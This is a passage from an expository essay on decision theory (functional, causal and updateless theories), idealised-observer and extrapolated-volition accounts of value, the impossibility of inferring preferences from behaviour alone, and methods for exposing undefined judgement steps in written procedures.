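The difference matters when an agent plays against a copy of itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other program cooperates. A causal theorist values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so she defects whatever p is. But the programs are identical, so one can't cooperate while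 the other defects. In FDT, changing the output of their shared function changes both moves, so the agent compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

It's much harder to say how such a change works in general. Suppose an engineer asks what would happen if 68 + 57 were 126. Calculators would presumably show 126 for that sum, but it's unclear whether 69 + 57 would still be 126, or whether a shopkeeper with crates of 68 and 57 apples would count 126. An FDT agent that will in fact take one box faces the same sort of question, because it must work out what would happen if its function returned "both boxes", which is mathematically impossible.

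Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) published his referee's report on the paper in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He complained that the paper gave no method for calculating probabilities under such an impossible supposition, which the paper itself had listed as the main open question. Schwarz pointed out that when mathematicians suppose something false, as in a proof by contradiction, they accept everything that follows from it, and from a contradiction everything follows. On that approach, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. He also asked what else a theorist should hold fixed when imagining that FDT gives a different answer in one problem. If its answers to other problems change too, an agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

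Schwarz suggested supposing instead that the agent is the kind who would choose the act. That supposition is at least possible, since such agents could exist. But somebody would still have to decide in what other ways those agents resemble her.

Readers defended FDT in the comments on Schwarz's report. One argued that when predictions are perfect, the situations in which FDT agents do worse than CDT agents can never arise, except those where someone sets out to punish FDT agents. For example, a perfect blackmailer would never threaten someone who would refuse to pay. Schwarz replied that he had meant blackmailers who are very reliable but not perfect. Another reader quoted the defence that anyone who receives a threat might exist only in the blackmailer's imagination, so how she would respond in a situation that never happens can affect what does happen. Schwarz answered that he was certain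 he was real. These replies address whether it makes sense to refuse to pay, but they don't provide the missing method.

In 2019, William MacAskill raised another difficulty, about when two systems count as running the same algorithm. He imagined a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. If people in its country read the minus sign as we read its absence, it might be doing the same sums as ours, but its circuits alone don't determine whether it is. The same doubt arose with the machine that never carries, which could be a broken adding machine or a working cipher machine. In FDT, this doubt affects how an agent should act, because the agent has to know which other systems would change along with it.

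Soares and Fallenstein had already recognised much of this problem. They asked how an agent could identify a copy of its algorithm written in a foreign programming language or in deliberately obscure code. Even a list of perfect copies wouldn't be enough, because an opponent might copy the agent's move 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise. They also found CDT underspecified, because a detailed model of the world contains transistors or neurons, and a person has to decide which of them make up "the act".

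### Searching for proofs

One response is to let the agent find the connections itself. In the proof-based version of UDT that Soares and Fallenstein describe, the world is a program that produces an outcome, the agent is a program that produces a policy, and the procedure is:

1. Take the best outcome not yet tried.
2. For each policy, look for a proof, using the standard axioms of arithmetic, that if the agent's program returns this policy, the world's program returns that outcome.
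3. If there is a proof, choose that policy. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

Suppose a blackmailer can predict an agent perfectly, and will threaten it only if it would pay. If threatened, the agent can pay $100 million or refuse and lose $150 million. The agent looks for a proof that one of these actions leads to the best outcome, which is losing nothing. It can prove this for refusing, because the blackmailer won't threaten an agent that would refuse. It can't prove it for paying, because an agent that would pay gets threatened, so it refuses. Nobody has to list the agent's copies in advance, since any proof about the world must already account for them. This seems the best reply to MacAskill's objection, although somebody still has to write the world and the agent as programs.

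The procedure needs an oracle to report whether a proof exists, which Soares and Fallenstein accept because they want a definition of the best choice rather than a usable program. The procedure can also find spurious proofs, which is a more serious problem. Suppose an agent always returns Low in a world where High gives 3, Medium gives 2 and Low gives 1. One can prove that this agent never returns Medium. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so one can also prove that if the agent returns Medium, the outcome is 3. If the search tries Medium first, it finds this valid proof and concludes that Medium is the best choice, even though Medium would give only 2.

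A procedure of this kind that evaluates its own choices can avoid the error. If it ever proved that it wouldn't return some policy, its search would then find that policy paired with the best outcome and return it, contradicting the proof. The axioms of arithmetic are consistent, so it never finds such a proof. A program that first proves what each of its acts would yield and then takes the best can still go wrong. Offered $5 or $10, it might find a proof that taking the $10 would yield nothing, and take the $5. The statement it proved is true because it never takes the $10.

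Proving what others will do can also be a disadvantage. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, a person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A person who knows only that the agent is a powerful predictor can write 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

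### Drawing the decision rule

MacDermott and colleagues take a different approach and add the agent's decision rule to the graph. In their mechanised causal graphs, every ordinary variable has a second variable above it, containing the rule that sets its probabilities. If D is the player's act, D̃ is her rule for choosing it. In Newcomb's problem, D̃ affects both the act and the predictor's rule. If U is the player's utility, E[U | …] is its expected value and d̃ is a particular rule, the three theories become three operations on one diagram:

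- EDT: find the act with the highest E[U | D = d];
- CDT: find the act with the highest E[U | do(D = d)];
- FDT: find the rule with the highest E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)].

The last formula also describes an updateless form of CDT, which chooses a rule without taking account of what the player has observed. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in if it expects the player to take only that box on seeing the money. A player who decides after looking has no causal or evidential reason to leave the $1,000 behind, but one who chooses a rule before looking does, because the rule affects whether the million is there.

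| | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| **CDT** | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| **Updateless EDT** | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| **Updateless CDT** | One box | One box | Defect |
| **FDT** | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT and FDT differ only over the twin, and the difference depends on what it means to change a program's policy. It could mean changing how the program's code compiles on one computer, which leaves the twin unaffected, or changing how it compiles everywhere, which changes the twin too. Each reading has its own causal graph. The technique makes the choice between them easy to see, but the modeller has to make it.

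MacDermott and colleagues say FDT has an "epistemic problem", because nobody can explain, even in principle, how an agent could discover the effects of changing a logical fact. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only ordinary correlations and seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined. Switching to it would remove the impossible suppositions, but the agent would still have to decide which other agents to learn the correlations from.

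### Committing before the evidence

An updateless agent does what it would have committed to before learning anything, so its choices depend heavily on what it believed at that point. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing heads, when it has nothing left to gain.

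They then suppose that the coin has an unknown bias, and that the agent watches some practice tosses first. If the tosses suggest a 95% chance of heads, whether it should pay depends on what the predictor considers after tails:

- If the predictor asks what the agent would have done after those same practice tosses, it should refuse, because paying is worthwhile only when the chance of heads is below 10/11, or about 91%.
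- If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses that the agent might have seen, it should pay. Its $100 then depends on how it would act after any of them, and before the practice tosses heads and tails were equally likely.

A modeller who says only that the predictor "knows what the agent would have done" has left this open.

Demski and colleagues also ask when such an agent would be content with its decision rule. They prove that UDT 1.1, a version that chooses its whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided only its outward behaviour affects its results. But no realistic agent could plan everything in one computation. UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, and their first theorem about it assumes these responses already fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". A later theorem replaces this with weaker assumptions, but one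 of them requires the agent to know how good its best future choice will be before it knows what that choice is.

They also acknowledge that a real agent needs time to work out what follows from what it knows, so its earliest beliefs could be almost anything, and it would be foolish to commit itself based on them. But if it thinks for longer first, it starts to use information that an updateless agent is supposed to ignore. They have not yet found a satisfactory way to decide how much it should think before committing. They list conditions that might help, but call these ideas preliminary.

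### Choosing a theory by its verdicts

The mathematics doesn't determine which of these theories is right, so philosophers often judge them by whether they give the right answers in examples. Schwarz imagines someone who can pay $1 to stop a blackmailer from ruining her, and thinks she would be insane to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares think she would be irrational to pay. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

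Anthony DiGiovanni thinks this method works backwards. He imagines a friend who has played an unfamiliar dice game at a casino. The rules were too complicated for the friend to work out the odds, but playing felt right, so the friend gave higher probabilities to the winning outcomes and found that playing maximised expected value. The arithmetic is correct, but it adds no support for playing, because the friend chose the probabilities to fit that answer.

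According to DiGiovanni, theorists also choose less obvious inputs to get the verdicts that feel right to them. Most people would refuse to give a stranger $5,000 meant for a malaria charity in exchange for a one-in-a-trillion chance of turning the universe into a utopia. Some theorists justify this refusal by putting a ceiling on utility, without asking whether they believe a utopia is worth so little. Others feel strongly that they should cooperate with an identical twin, and adopt functional decision theory's picture of a person as an algorithm because it gives that result. DiGiovanni feels the same pull, but thinks theorists should first ask whether a person is an algorithm.

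He argues that a verdict such as "she should cooperate" is only the claim that there are decisive reasons to cooperate, so it can't be one of those reasons. He thinks verdicts are useful for discovering possible reasons, which people should then assess independently. Reasons may also need support, but he thinks some are compelling in themselves. For example, people should prefer one act to another if it would certainly have better consequences.

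Many philosophers give verdicts more weight, and adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree, a method called reflective equilibrium. Joyce's car park example supports this approach. Dominance sounds at least as compelling as DiGiovanni's example of a reason, and the easiest way to discover that it needs a restriction is to notice that the driver obviously ought to pay. DiGiovanni could answer that the driver's real reason to pay is the effect on the man, and that the verdict merely helped people find that reason. But people might not have looked for it if they had trusted dominance more than the verdict.

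A strong verdict might also be evidence of reasons that nobody has yet put into words. DiGiovanni accepts this in principle, but wants to see a record of such verdicts proving correct. This seems a fair way to distinguish between cases. People's intuitions about protection rackets have had a chance to improve, because drivers who refuse to pay soon have their windscreens broken, but nobody has had any practice with perfect predictors or identical copies of themselves.

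One way to try to avoid relying on intuitions is to compare how much each kind of agent loses. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher writes to demand $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. An evidential theorist who gets the letter will pay, because paying is proof that there is no scandal. The evidential theorist's expected loss is therefore 99.6% of $100 million plus 0.4% of $150 million, or about $100 million. An agent that always refuses has an expected loss of only $600,000.

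This comparison does not decisively defeat EDT, because it evaluates policies before the letter arrives. An evidential theorist who already has the letter can point out that everyone who receives it and pays loses $100 million, while everyone who receives it and refuses loses $150 million. DiGiovanni replies to all such contests that decision theorists disagree about what performing better means, so they cannot settle the matter by asking which theory performs best.

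## Procedures that ask an idealised person

Decision theorists who can't agree about paying a blackmailer might agree to trust someone who knew every relevant fact and never reasoned badly. Several moral theories build such a person into their definition of what is right or good. They have the form:

X is right if and only if person P, made ideal in ways I, would approve of X.

Asking P is a judgement step, because she doesn't exist and the theorist has to work out what she would say. It reads like a declared query because it names the person whose opinion counts, as does the housing office's revised rule, under which the senior officer rates each applicant's need. But the officer is a real person whom applicants can write to.

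### Ideal observers and full information

The best-known version is Roderick Firth's, from *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine all of them vividly at once. She has no personal interest in the case and no passions about particular people, and her reactions are consistent. She is otherwise a normal human being. An act is right if any such observer would approve of it.

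Firth chose these traits by looking at how people already correct their moral opinions, and the traits exclude many bad ways of deciding who gets a flat. The observer knows how cold it is to sleep in a car in March and how damp affects a child's lungs, and she has no relatives on the waiting list. But the traits don't determine how many cold nights in a car outweigh a child's cough. A theorist who states the observer's answer has probably tried to be impartial and then reported their own reaction.

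Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two observers might have all of Firth's traits and still react differently. If one approved of an act and the other disapproved, the act would be neither right nor wrong by Firth's definition, which requires that any ideal observer would react the same way. Firth needs "normal" to rule this out, but people who are normal in every ordinary sense disagree about the flat.

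Other philosophers have used full information to define what is good for one particular person. Suppose Nora is choosing between touring as a musician and teaching in a village school. On such an account, the better life for her is the one she would prefer if she knew what both were like. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel asks how she could come to know this. Reading reports might not be enough, so she may have to experience each life. But the life she tries first may change how she sees the second. After touring, for example, she may find the village dull. Ten possible lives could be experienced in 3,628,800 different orders, and some lives can't be experienced properly after the others. Sobel's example is the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what other lives are like.

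Nora could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. This removes the effect of order, but Sobel doubts that a person could take in so many lives at once and still judge them sensibly. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that someone who could do this might have a very different personality from Nora, and it's unclear why Nora should accept that person's verdict. A theorist could keep some of Nora's traits fixed, such as her shyness. But to choose which ones, the theorist has to know which traits help her recognise a good life, and the account was supposed to explain what a good life is.

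Both objections have replies. Peter Railton has the informed Nora say what she would want her actual self to want, so she can recommend a quiet life without wanting one herself. This helps with the difference in personality, but not with order. A theorist could also count only the verdicts Nora would reach in every order. That seems reasonable, but it may leave no verdict on exactly the choices she finds hard.

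To avoid circularity, a theorist could describe the process without using any values. Brandt tried this in 1979 by describing a process in which a person repeatedly and vividly imagines the relevant facts at an appropriate time. The word "appropriate" may be harmless if it only means a time when the facts can affect her desires, but if it means a time when she would judge well, Rosati's objection applies again.

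### Morality as a computation

Yudkowsky treated fairness as a definite function in his argument about the blueberry pie. He had already described morality in a similar way in 2008, as an idealised computation that people's actual moral thinking carries out imperfectly. In his example, someone sees a slave being whipped and at first finds nothing wrong with it. At home, she imagines herself in the slave's place and concludes that slavery is wrong, though she has learned nothing new about the outside world. Similarly, someone who knows that a rectangle of pebbles has 19 on one side and 103 on the other can work out, without further observation, that there are 1,957.

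People can also get the computation wrong, as a calculator does if a cosmic ray makes it show 1959. The calculator's answer is an error only compared with the sum somebody meant it to do, as with the machine that never carries. Yudkowsky later wrote in *By Which It May Be Judged* that people who judge the universe compare it to "a logical referent", which is not in the universe.

A reader called Richard asked what determines which computation a brain is imperfectly carrying out. The physical facts cover everything the brain does, including its mistakes, so somebody has to decide which parts are mistakes. Another reader answered that someone who has miscalculated will correct the answer when shown the mistake, but someone with a different morality won't. Richard replied that a person might be open to several different corrections, each leading to a conclusion they would then defend against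 any further argument. Nothing about the person would show which conclusion was the true output. His objection is similar to Sobel's, but it concerns arguments rather than lives.

A third reader imagined that 90% of calculators gave 19 × 103 as 1967. People could expose the error by counting pebbles, but they can check a moral answer only against other people's moral thinking. One defence of Yudkowsky was that engineers build sound bridges without a perfect model of the universe. This defence works when all the plausible versions of a person's morality agree, as they presumably do about slavery, but it doesn't help the housing clerk.

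In *Morality Isn’t Logical*, Wei Dai argued that a careful method of reasoning should reach the same conclusion regardless of the order of the arguments or the reasoner's mood. Dai saw no evidence that moral reasoning does this, and suggested that someone thinking about fairness may be "taking a random walk" from one conclusion to the next. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky said he didn't claim to have described morality in a form a machine could execute. His moral arguments appeal to reasons he hopes other people share, but he believes an exact description of those reasons exists.

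Dai then asked how the parts fit together. Decision theory also has black boxes, but theorists specify what goes into each one and what comes out. Nobody had specified the part that takes in moral arguments and produces a utility function. One commenter compared the situation to the Pythagoreans, who argued about numbers without clear definitions and split into factions, although mathematicians later made the subject exact. Dai agreed that this might happen to morality. But he pointed out that theorists can expect the correct decision theory to be fairly simple, which narrows the search, whereas human values may be too complicated to narrow the search in this way.

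### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want under better conditions, a goal he called coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* explains the idea as it applies to one person. In its example, a friend asks you for orange juice, but the refrigerator has only lemonade. You imagine what your friend would want if he knew this, and bring him the lemonade.

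This is a sensible way to treat a thirsty friend, partly because he can refuse the glass. Extrapolating the wishes of humanity takes many more steps, and nobody has defined the operations they need:

| Operation | What somebody would have to specify |
|---|---|
| Choose whose wishes count | Whether to include infants, or people not yet born |
| Model each mind | Which of a person's acts express wishes and which are mistakes |
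| Add knowledge | Which facts, in which order, and how vividly |
| Add time to consider arguments | How to recognise an argument that changes someone's mind illegitimately |
| Make people more as they wish to be | Whether the present person or the improved one approves each change |
| Let people develop together | Who meets whom, and for how long |
| Combine the results | How much agreement is enough, and what to do without it |

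For the fourth operation, Arbital adds the condition that the arguments aren't "hacking my brain". Most people would recognise a clear case, such as hypnosis. But a moving speech about a hungry child may change a listener's mind either by overwhelming him or by helping him imagine the facts, which is what Firth's observer does. To tell these effects apart, a programmer would need much of the moral knowledge that the extrapolation was meant to provide.

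Some of these choices may turn out not to matter. If everyone arrived at the same wishes whatever the order, nobody would have to pick an order or solve Xannon's problem of weighing people's opinions. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how much people would converge. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. But a reader named Marcello pointed out early on that small differences at the start of the process could lead to large ones at the end. In *Is this a fair summary?*, another reader worries that people's moral intuitions already differ too widely for humanity to have a coherent volition. No experiment would settle this, since it would require the idealised people.

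### Christiano's mathematical person

EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* uses that term for any attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example through what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to do this precisely. He didn't think the result was an adequate way to control an AI, but as far as he knew it was the first exact goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences. In outline, it works like this:

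1. Record in great detail what one person's brain takes in and how it responds.
2. Consider every computer program that reproduces the recordings, giving more weight to shorter ones. Use the result, h, as a mathematical model of the person.
3. Write a program, e, for a virtual room where h can think for an extremely long time with the help of an immensely powerful computer.
4. Let U be the number that h finally returns. The AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

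The last step works only if the person in the room returns a number that depends on how the real AI behaves. She might use her computer to simulate the world with the AI in it and score what happens. The AI only has to predict roughly what h would return, so it never has to run any of this itself. It could learn about h's likely output by watching real people or asking them.

This is a real improvement on Firth. The name need(x) has no function behind it, whereas U is a definite number, provided the calculation finishes, even if nobody ever learns its value. To make U exact, Christiano had to fix several choices. Somebody has to choose the person, and one reader asked how to tell whether she is clever enough for the task. Somebody also has to choose the programming language, because the length of a program depends on it, and decide how to furnish the room, whether she has company, and how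 to stop her from going mad.

The proposal also fixes the form of her answer in advance. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* criticises it for assuming consequentialism, the view that only results matter morally, and suggests that people favour this view because it is the easiest to teach a computer. Someone who thinks promises are binding regardless of the results might not accept a single number as an answer.

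Also, h might not behave as the person would in such an odd situation. The recordings come from ordinary life, and two programs could match all of them but act differently after a thousand years in a virtual room, much as addition and quaddition agree on every sum Jones has done. Christiano later worried that a hypothetical human very unlike any real one might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions. He also doubted that every AI able to gain power could reason about such an abstract definition. His later version relied on people living in the real world under an AI's protection.

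The idealised person could also handle the previous section's problem. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano starts with U(w), how good he would judge an outcome w to be after an idealised process of reflection. An AI could instead maximise U′(a), his considered judgement of an act a, which would leave the dispute about Newcomb's problem to his wiser self. He wasn't sure this was a satisfactory substitute, but he also wasn't convinced that an AI couldn't handle decision theory for him.

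### The same behaviour with opposite values

Christiano's definition takes the person's final answer as it stands, including any mistakes. Another approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, is to observe what people do and infer what they want. People often act against their own interests, so the observer has to infer their values and their errors together. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone can't separate people's values from their errors.

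They describe a person by two functions. The reward function R gives each act in each situation a value from −1 to 1. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and forgetfulness. If π is what the person does in every possible situation, then a pair (p, R) fits her when

p(R) = π.

The observer is assumed to know π completely, so no further observation can help.

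Suppose Priya can have tea or coffee, and always takes tea. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest value | 1 | −1 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest value | −1 | 1 | Tea |
| Indifferent: picks tea whatever the values | 0 | 0 | Tea |

The second row is the first with two minus signs. If p is the rational planner, its negative is defined by −p(R) = p(−R). Giving the negative planner the negative reward then produces

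−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R),

which is tea again. The same algebra works for any planner and any reward, however complicated.

An AI that accepts the second row will bring Priya coffee. If the first row is true, she gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2, which is the largest possible. If the AI tossed a coin to choose the drink, her average loss would be 1 under either row. This agrees with an earlier result that the paper cites: whatever an AI does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

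If the observer asks Priya what she wants, her answer is also part of π, which covers everything she does. An anti-rational Priya who hates tea would say she loves it, because she is anti-rational in what she says as well as in what she drinks. Her answer is evidence only if the observer already assumes that she tends to tell the truth about what she wants.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

The anti-rational Priya seems absurd, and scientists usually rule out absurd theories that fit the data by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. One short instruction turns (p, R) into (−p, −R), and the same instruction turns it back, so the two lengths differ by at most a small constant in any reasonable programming language.

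A small difference in length could still matter, because the usual formal version of Occam's razor halves a program's probability for every extra bit. A ten-bit difference would favour the shorter pair by about 1,000 to 1. But the proof applies equally in both directions, so it gives no reason to expect the intended pair to be the shorter one.

Pairs like the indifferent planner do even better on simplicity. Any pair that fits Priya generates π, so π can't be much more complicated than the simplest such pair. Given π, a few more instructions produce a planner that ignores its reward and outputs π. A few different instructions produce a reward of 1 for whatever Priya does and 0 for everything else, under which she is perfectly rational. Both pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit her.

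The intended pair is probably much longer, because it has to specify Priya's biases exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include such differences. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the intended pair is longer without proving it, and call the claim a conjecture. They also admit that one could invent a language in which the intended pair is a single character, though somebody would have to know the pair to design that language.

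The observer could also look inside the person's head. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker with a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. If Alice were a program, the observer could check whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning, based on the cards, is above 50%, or when her estimate based on Bob's behaviour is below 50%. That would settle the matter only if the variable named for her cards really represented her cards, and neurons aren't labelled with what they represent.

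### Normative assumptions and later work

People regularly work out what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they didn't learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. For Priya, it might be enough to assume that people usually choose the drink they prefer when both cost the same. This rules out the last two rows of the table.

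Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. If d is the value of tea minus the value of coffee, one common formula is

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)).

If Priya takes tea 80% of the time, βd must be ln 4, or about 1.39. Tea is then worth 1.39 more to her than coffee if β = 1, and 1.39 less if β = −1. The choices determine only the product, so the researcher has to choose the sign and size of β. Making β positive is easy to defend, but the formula also treats all errors as random. If Priya takes tea every morning because it's nearer the door, a program using this formula will infer a strong preference for tea.

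More detailed assumptions are harder to agree on. The paper cites studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and others in which people disagreed about which choice was rational or changed their minds after hearing an argument. An assumption that fits one observer's idea of a mistake may therefore misdescribe the person observed.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, compares this with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. Two accounts of Priya's preferences may also make identical predictions about her, but an AI trying to help her has to choose between them, because it should fetch tea under one account and coffee under the other.

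Some later work tries to assume less. One method starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this a promising first attempt. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have since worked out mathematically how far people's behaviour can depart from the standard assumptions before a program infers the wrong reward. Researchers can use this result to identify which mistakes are dangerous, but they still can't tell from it which assumption is true of Priya.

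Armstrong has moved on to a related problem, which he discusses in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). He wants an AI to extend the concepts it already has to new situations, rather than rely on an idealised person. For example, an AI that has learned to recognise hot dogs would have to extend "hot dog" sensibly when it sees a new combination of sausage and bread. Almost any answer will do in that case, but if the concept is "harm" or "consent", somebody will have to decide what counts as sensible.

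## Finding judgement steps by rewriting the procedure

Readers easily overlook words like "sensible" and "need" because they supply a meaning for them without noticing. An official can look for such words in a long procedure by replacing its names with meaningless symbols, turning it into a computer program, or swapping one of its human choices for another. These tests expose different judgements, and people can make a procedure pass each one without removing the judgement.

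### Replacing the names

AI researchers in the 1970s liked to give parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. Drew McDermott, one of them, complained in a 1976 paper that a programmer who does this has assumed what he was supposed to show, and may mislead himself more than anyone. He suggested renaming the part G0034 and seeing whether anybody still believed that it carried out some of the process of understanding. Ireson-Paine's short review of the 1976 paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains that such names describe what the programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does.

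An official can apply McDermott's test to any written procedure:

1. List the names of its quantities, functions and labels.
2. Replace each name with a meaningless symbol wherever it appears, including in any definition.
3. Leave alone the operations that every executor already knows, such as "add" and "larger than".
4. Give the result and some inputs to a stranger who doesn't know what the procedure is for, and see where they get stuck.

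A routine for sorting numbers survives this easily:

1. Set SORTED to "yes".
2. Go along SCORES from left to right. Whenever a number is larger than the one after it, swap them and set SORTED to "no".
3. If SORTED is "no", go back to line 1. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose we rename SORTED to G1 and SCORES to G2, and the stranger starts with 10, 11, 8. The first pass gives 10, 8, 11 and the second gives 8, 10, 11. The third pass makes no swaps, so the stranger stops. By then they can probably see what the routine does, and might themselves call it sorting.

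The housing office's rule becomes "For each x in G3, compute G4(x), and give G5 to whoever has the highest G4(x)". The stranger can't begin, because G4 could be need, height or any other measure.

McDermott's example was a program that represented "happiness is a state of mind" as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). He renamed STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, which already made the program look less impressive. In *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky renames all three parts, leaving G1071(G1072, G1073). Nobody could tell whether the result was about happiness or hamburgers, and he points out that the deleted English names "don't grow back".

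He then asks the same question about knowledge, whether someone who forgot a fact could work it out again. If a program that only stores "seven plus six is thirteen" loses that fact, a person has to type it back in, but a program that can add can recalculate it. This suggests a stricter test of deleting a value from the procedure and seeing whether the rest of the specification restores it.

The stricter test catches things that renaming misses. Suppose the office keeps forty need scores in a table. The program still runs with meaningless names, since it only has to look up a number for each applicant. But if somebody deletes one applicant's 7, nobody can recover it from the text. If the office instead uses its formula of three points for each child plus one for each month without a home, a clerk can recalculate a lost score from the applicant's form. However, if somebody deletes the 3 from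 the formula, the clerk can't tell whether the missing number was 3 or 2. Someone who lost the 2.54 from a conversion of inches into centimetres, by contrast, could recover it from the definition of an inch.

The formula passes McDermott's original test. It becomes G4(x) = 3 × G6(x) + G7(x), where G6 and G7 are boxes on the form, and the stranger can award the flat without learning that G6 means children. The test shows that the formula is complete, but not whether a child should count for three points.

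Renaming can also raise false alarms. If the instruction "write down the number of children" becomes "write down the number of G8s", the stranger gets stuck, although interviewers would agree on the number of children in most households. The test therefore can't show whether people apply an undefined word consistently.

### Banning the word

Once renaming has shown that the text doesn't define "need", the office still has to find out what its staff meant by the word. Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* (2008) recommends a method based on the party game Taboo, in which players describe something without using its name or the most obvious clues. People who disagree restate their claims without the disputed word or its synonyms.

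In his example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. When they avoid the word "sound", Albert claims that the tree produces acoustic vibrations and Barry claims that nobody has an auditory experience, so both can be right. The method can also expose a disagreement that a shared word hides. Albert and Barry might both call Socrates human, even though only one of them expects hemlock to kill him.

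Suppose two housing officers disagree about whether the family in the damp room or the man in his car needs the flat more. They agree not to say "need", "priority", "deserving" or "vulnerable". One then predicts that the child will keep getting chest infections. The other predicts that the man will lose his job because he can't wash or sleep properly. If either doubts the other's prediction, a doctor or an employer might help. If they accept both predictions, their remaining disagreement is about which outcome is worse, and the clerk has to make that same judgement to evaluate need(x).

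*Replace the Symbol with the Substance* recommends describing a thing without its usual name, rather than finding a synonym. A baseball bat, for example, becomes a long, tapering wooden rod. An office that changes "need" to "vulnerability" has only found a synonym, which would not help it find the judgement step.

Yudkowsky thinks banning a word works much better than asking people to define it. That may be true for understanding a dispute, but the clerk still needs a definition. The officers' descriptions of chest infections and lost jobs don't contain one, because they don't specify how many infections are as bad as losing a job.

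### Writing the procedure as code

A program can't calculate need(x) if nobody has defined it, so writing a procedure as code should reveal what is missing. To use this as a test:

1. Give the text to a programmer who didn't write it and can't put questions to its author.
2. Ask the programmer to record every question that the text leaves open, without answering it.
3. Run the program on ordinary cases and on some awkward ones.

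With the flat procedure, the programmer gets stuck at need(x) straight away. The awkward cases reveal smaller gaps, because the text doesn't cover a three-way tie or a flat that nobody has applied for. Many programs will crash when they look up the highest score in an empty list. The stranger in the renaming test might never meet either case.

Some programming languages help by requiring users to be explicit. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, which French tax officials are using to upgrade their systems. M++ programs are meant to follow the structure of the tax code. Another language, Turnip, requires coders to define every term before they use it and to give it a type, such as a number, a date, a length of time, or an "atom" (a statement that can be true or false). Coders then write if–then rules and mark each one as creating an obligation, a permission, a prohibition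 or an exemption.

When two rules lead to opposite conclusions, Turnip draws neither conclusion until the coder declares one rule to be stronger. Suppose a housing office has one rule that homeless people qualify for a flat and another that property owners don't. A man who sleeps in his car but owns a derelict barn falls under both. A busy clerk might follow whichever rule came to mind, but Turnip can't decide the man's case until somebody ranks the rules.

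Turnip places fewer requirements on what makes an atom true. A coder could create an atom called "applicant.hasGreatestNeed" and write rules that use it. The program would accept this and wait for someone to enter "true" or "false", which would repeat the problem with McDermott's UNDERSTAND. In one Australian project, coders put an asterisk in the description of any atom that needed human interpretation. This has some of what a declared query provides, but it works only if the coder notices the judgement, and it doesn't identify who should make it.

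*From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers now question the earlier view that coding a law is close to literal translation. If it were, people who coded the same law separately should produce similar programs.

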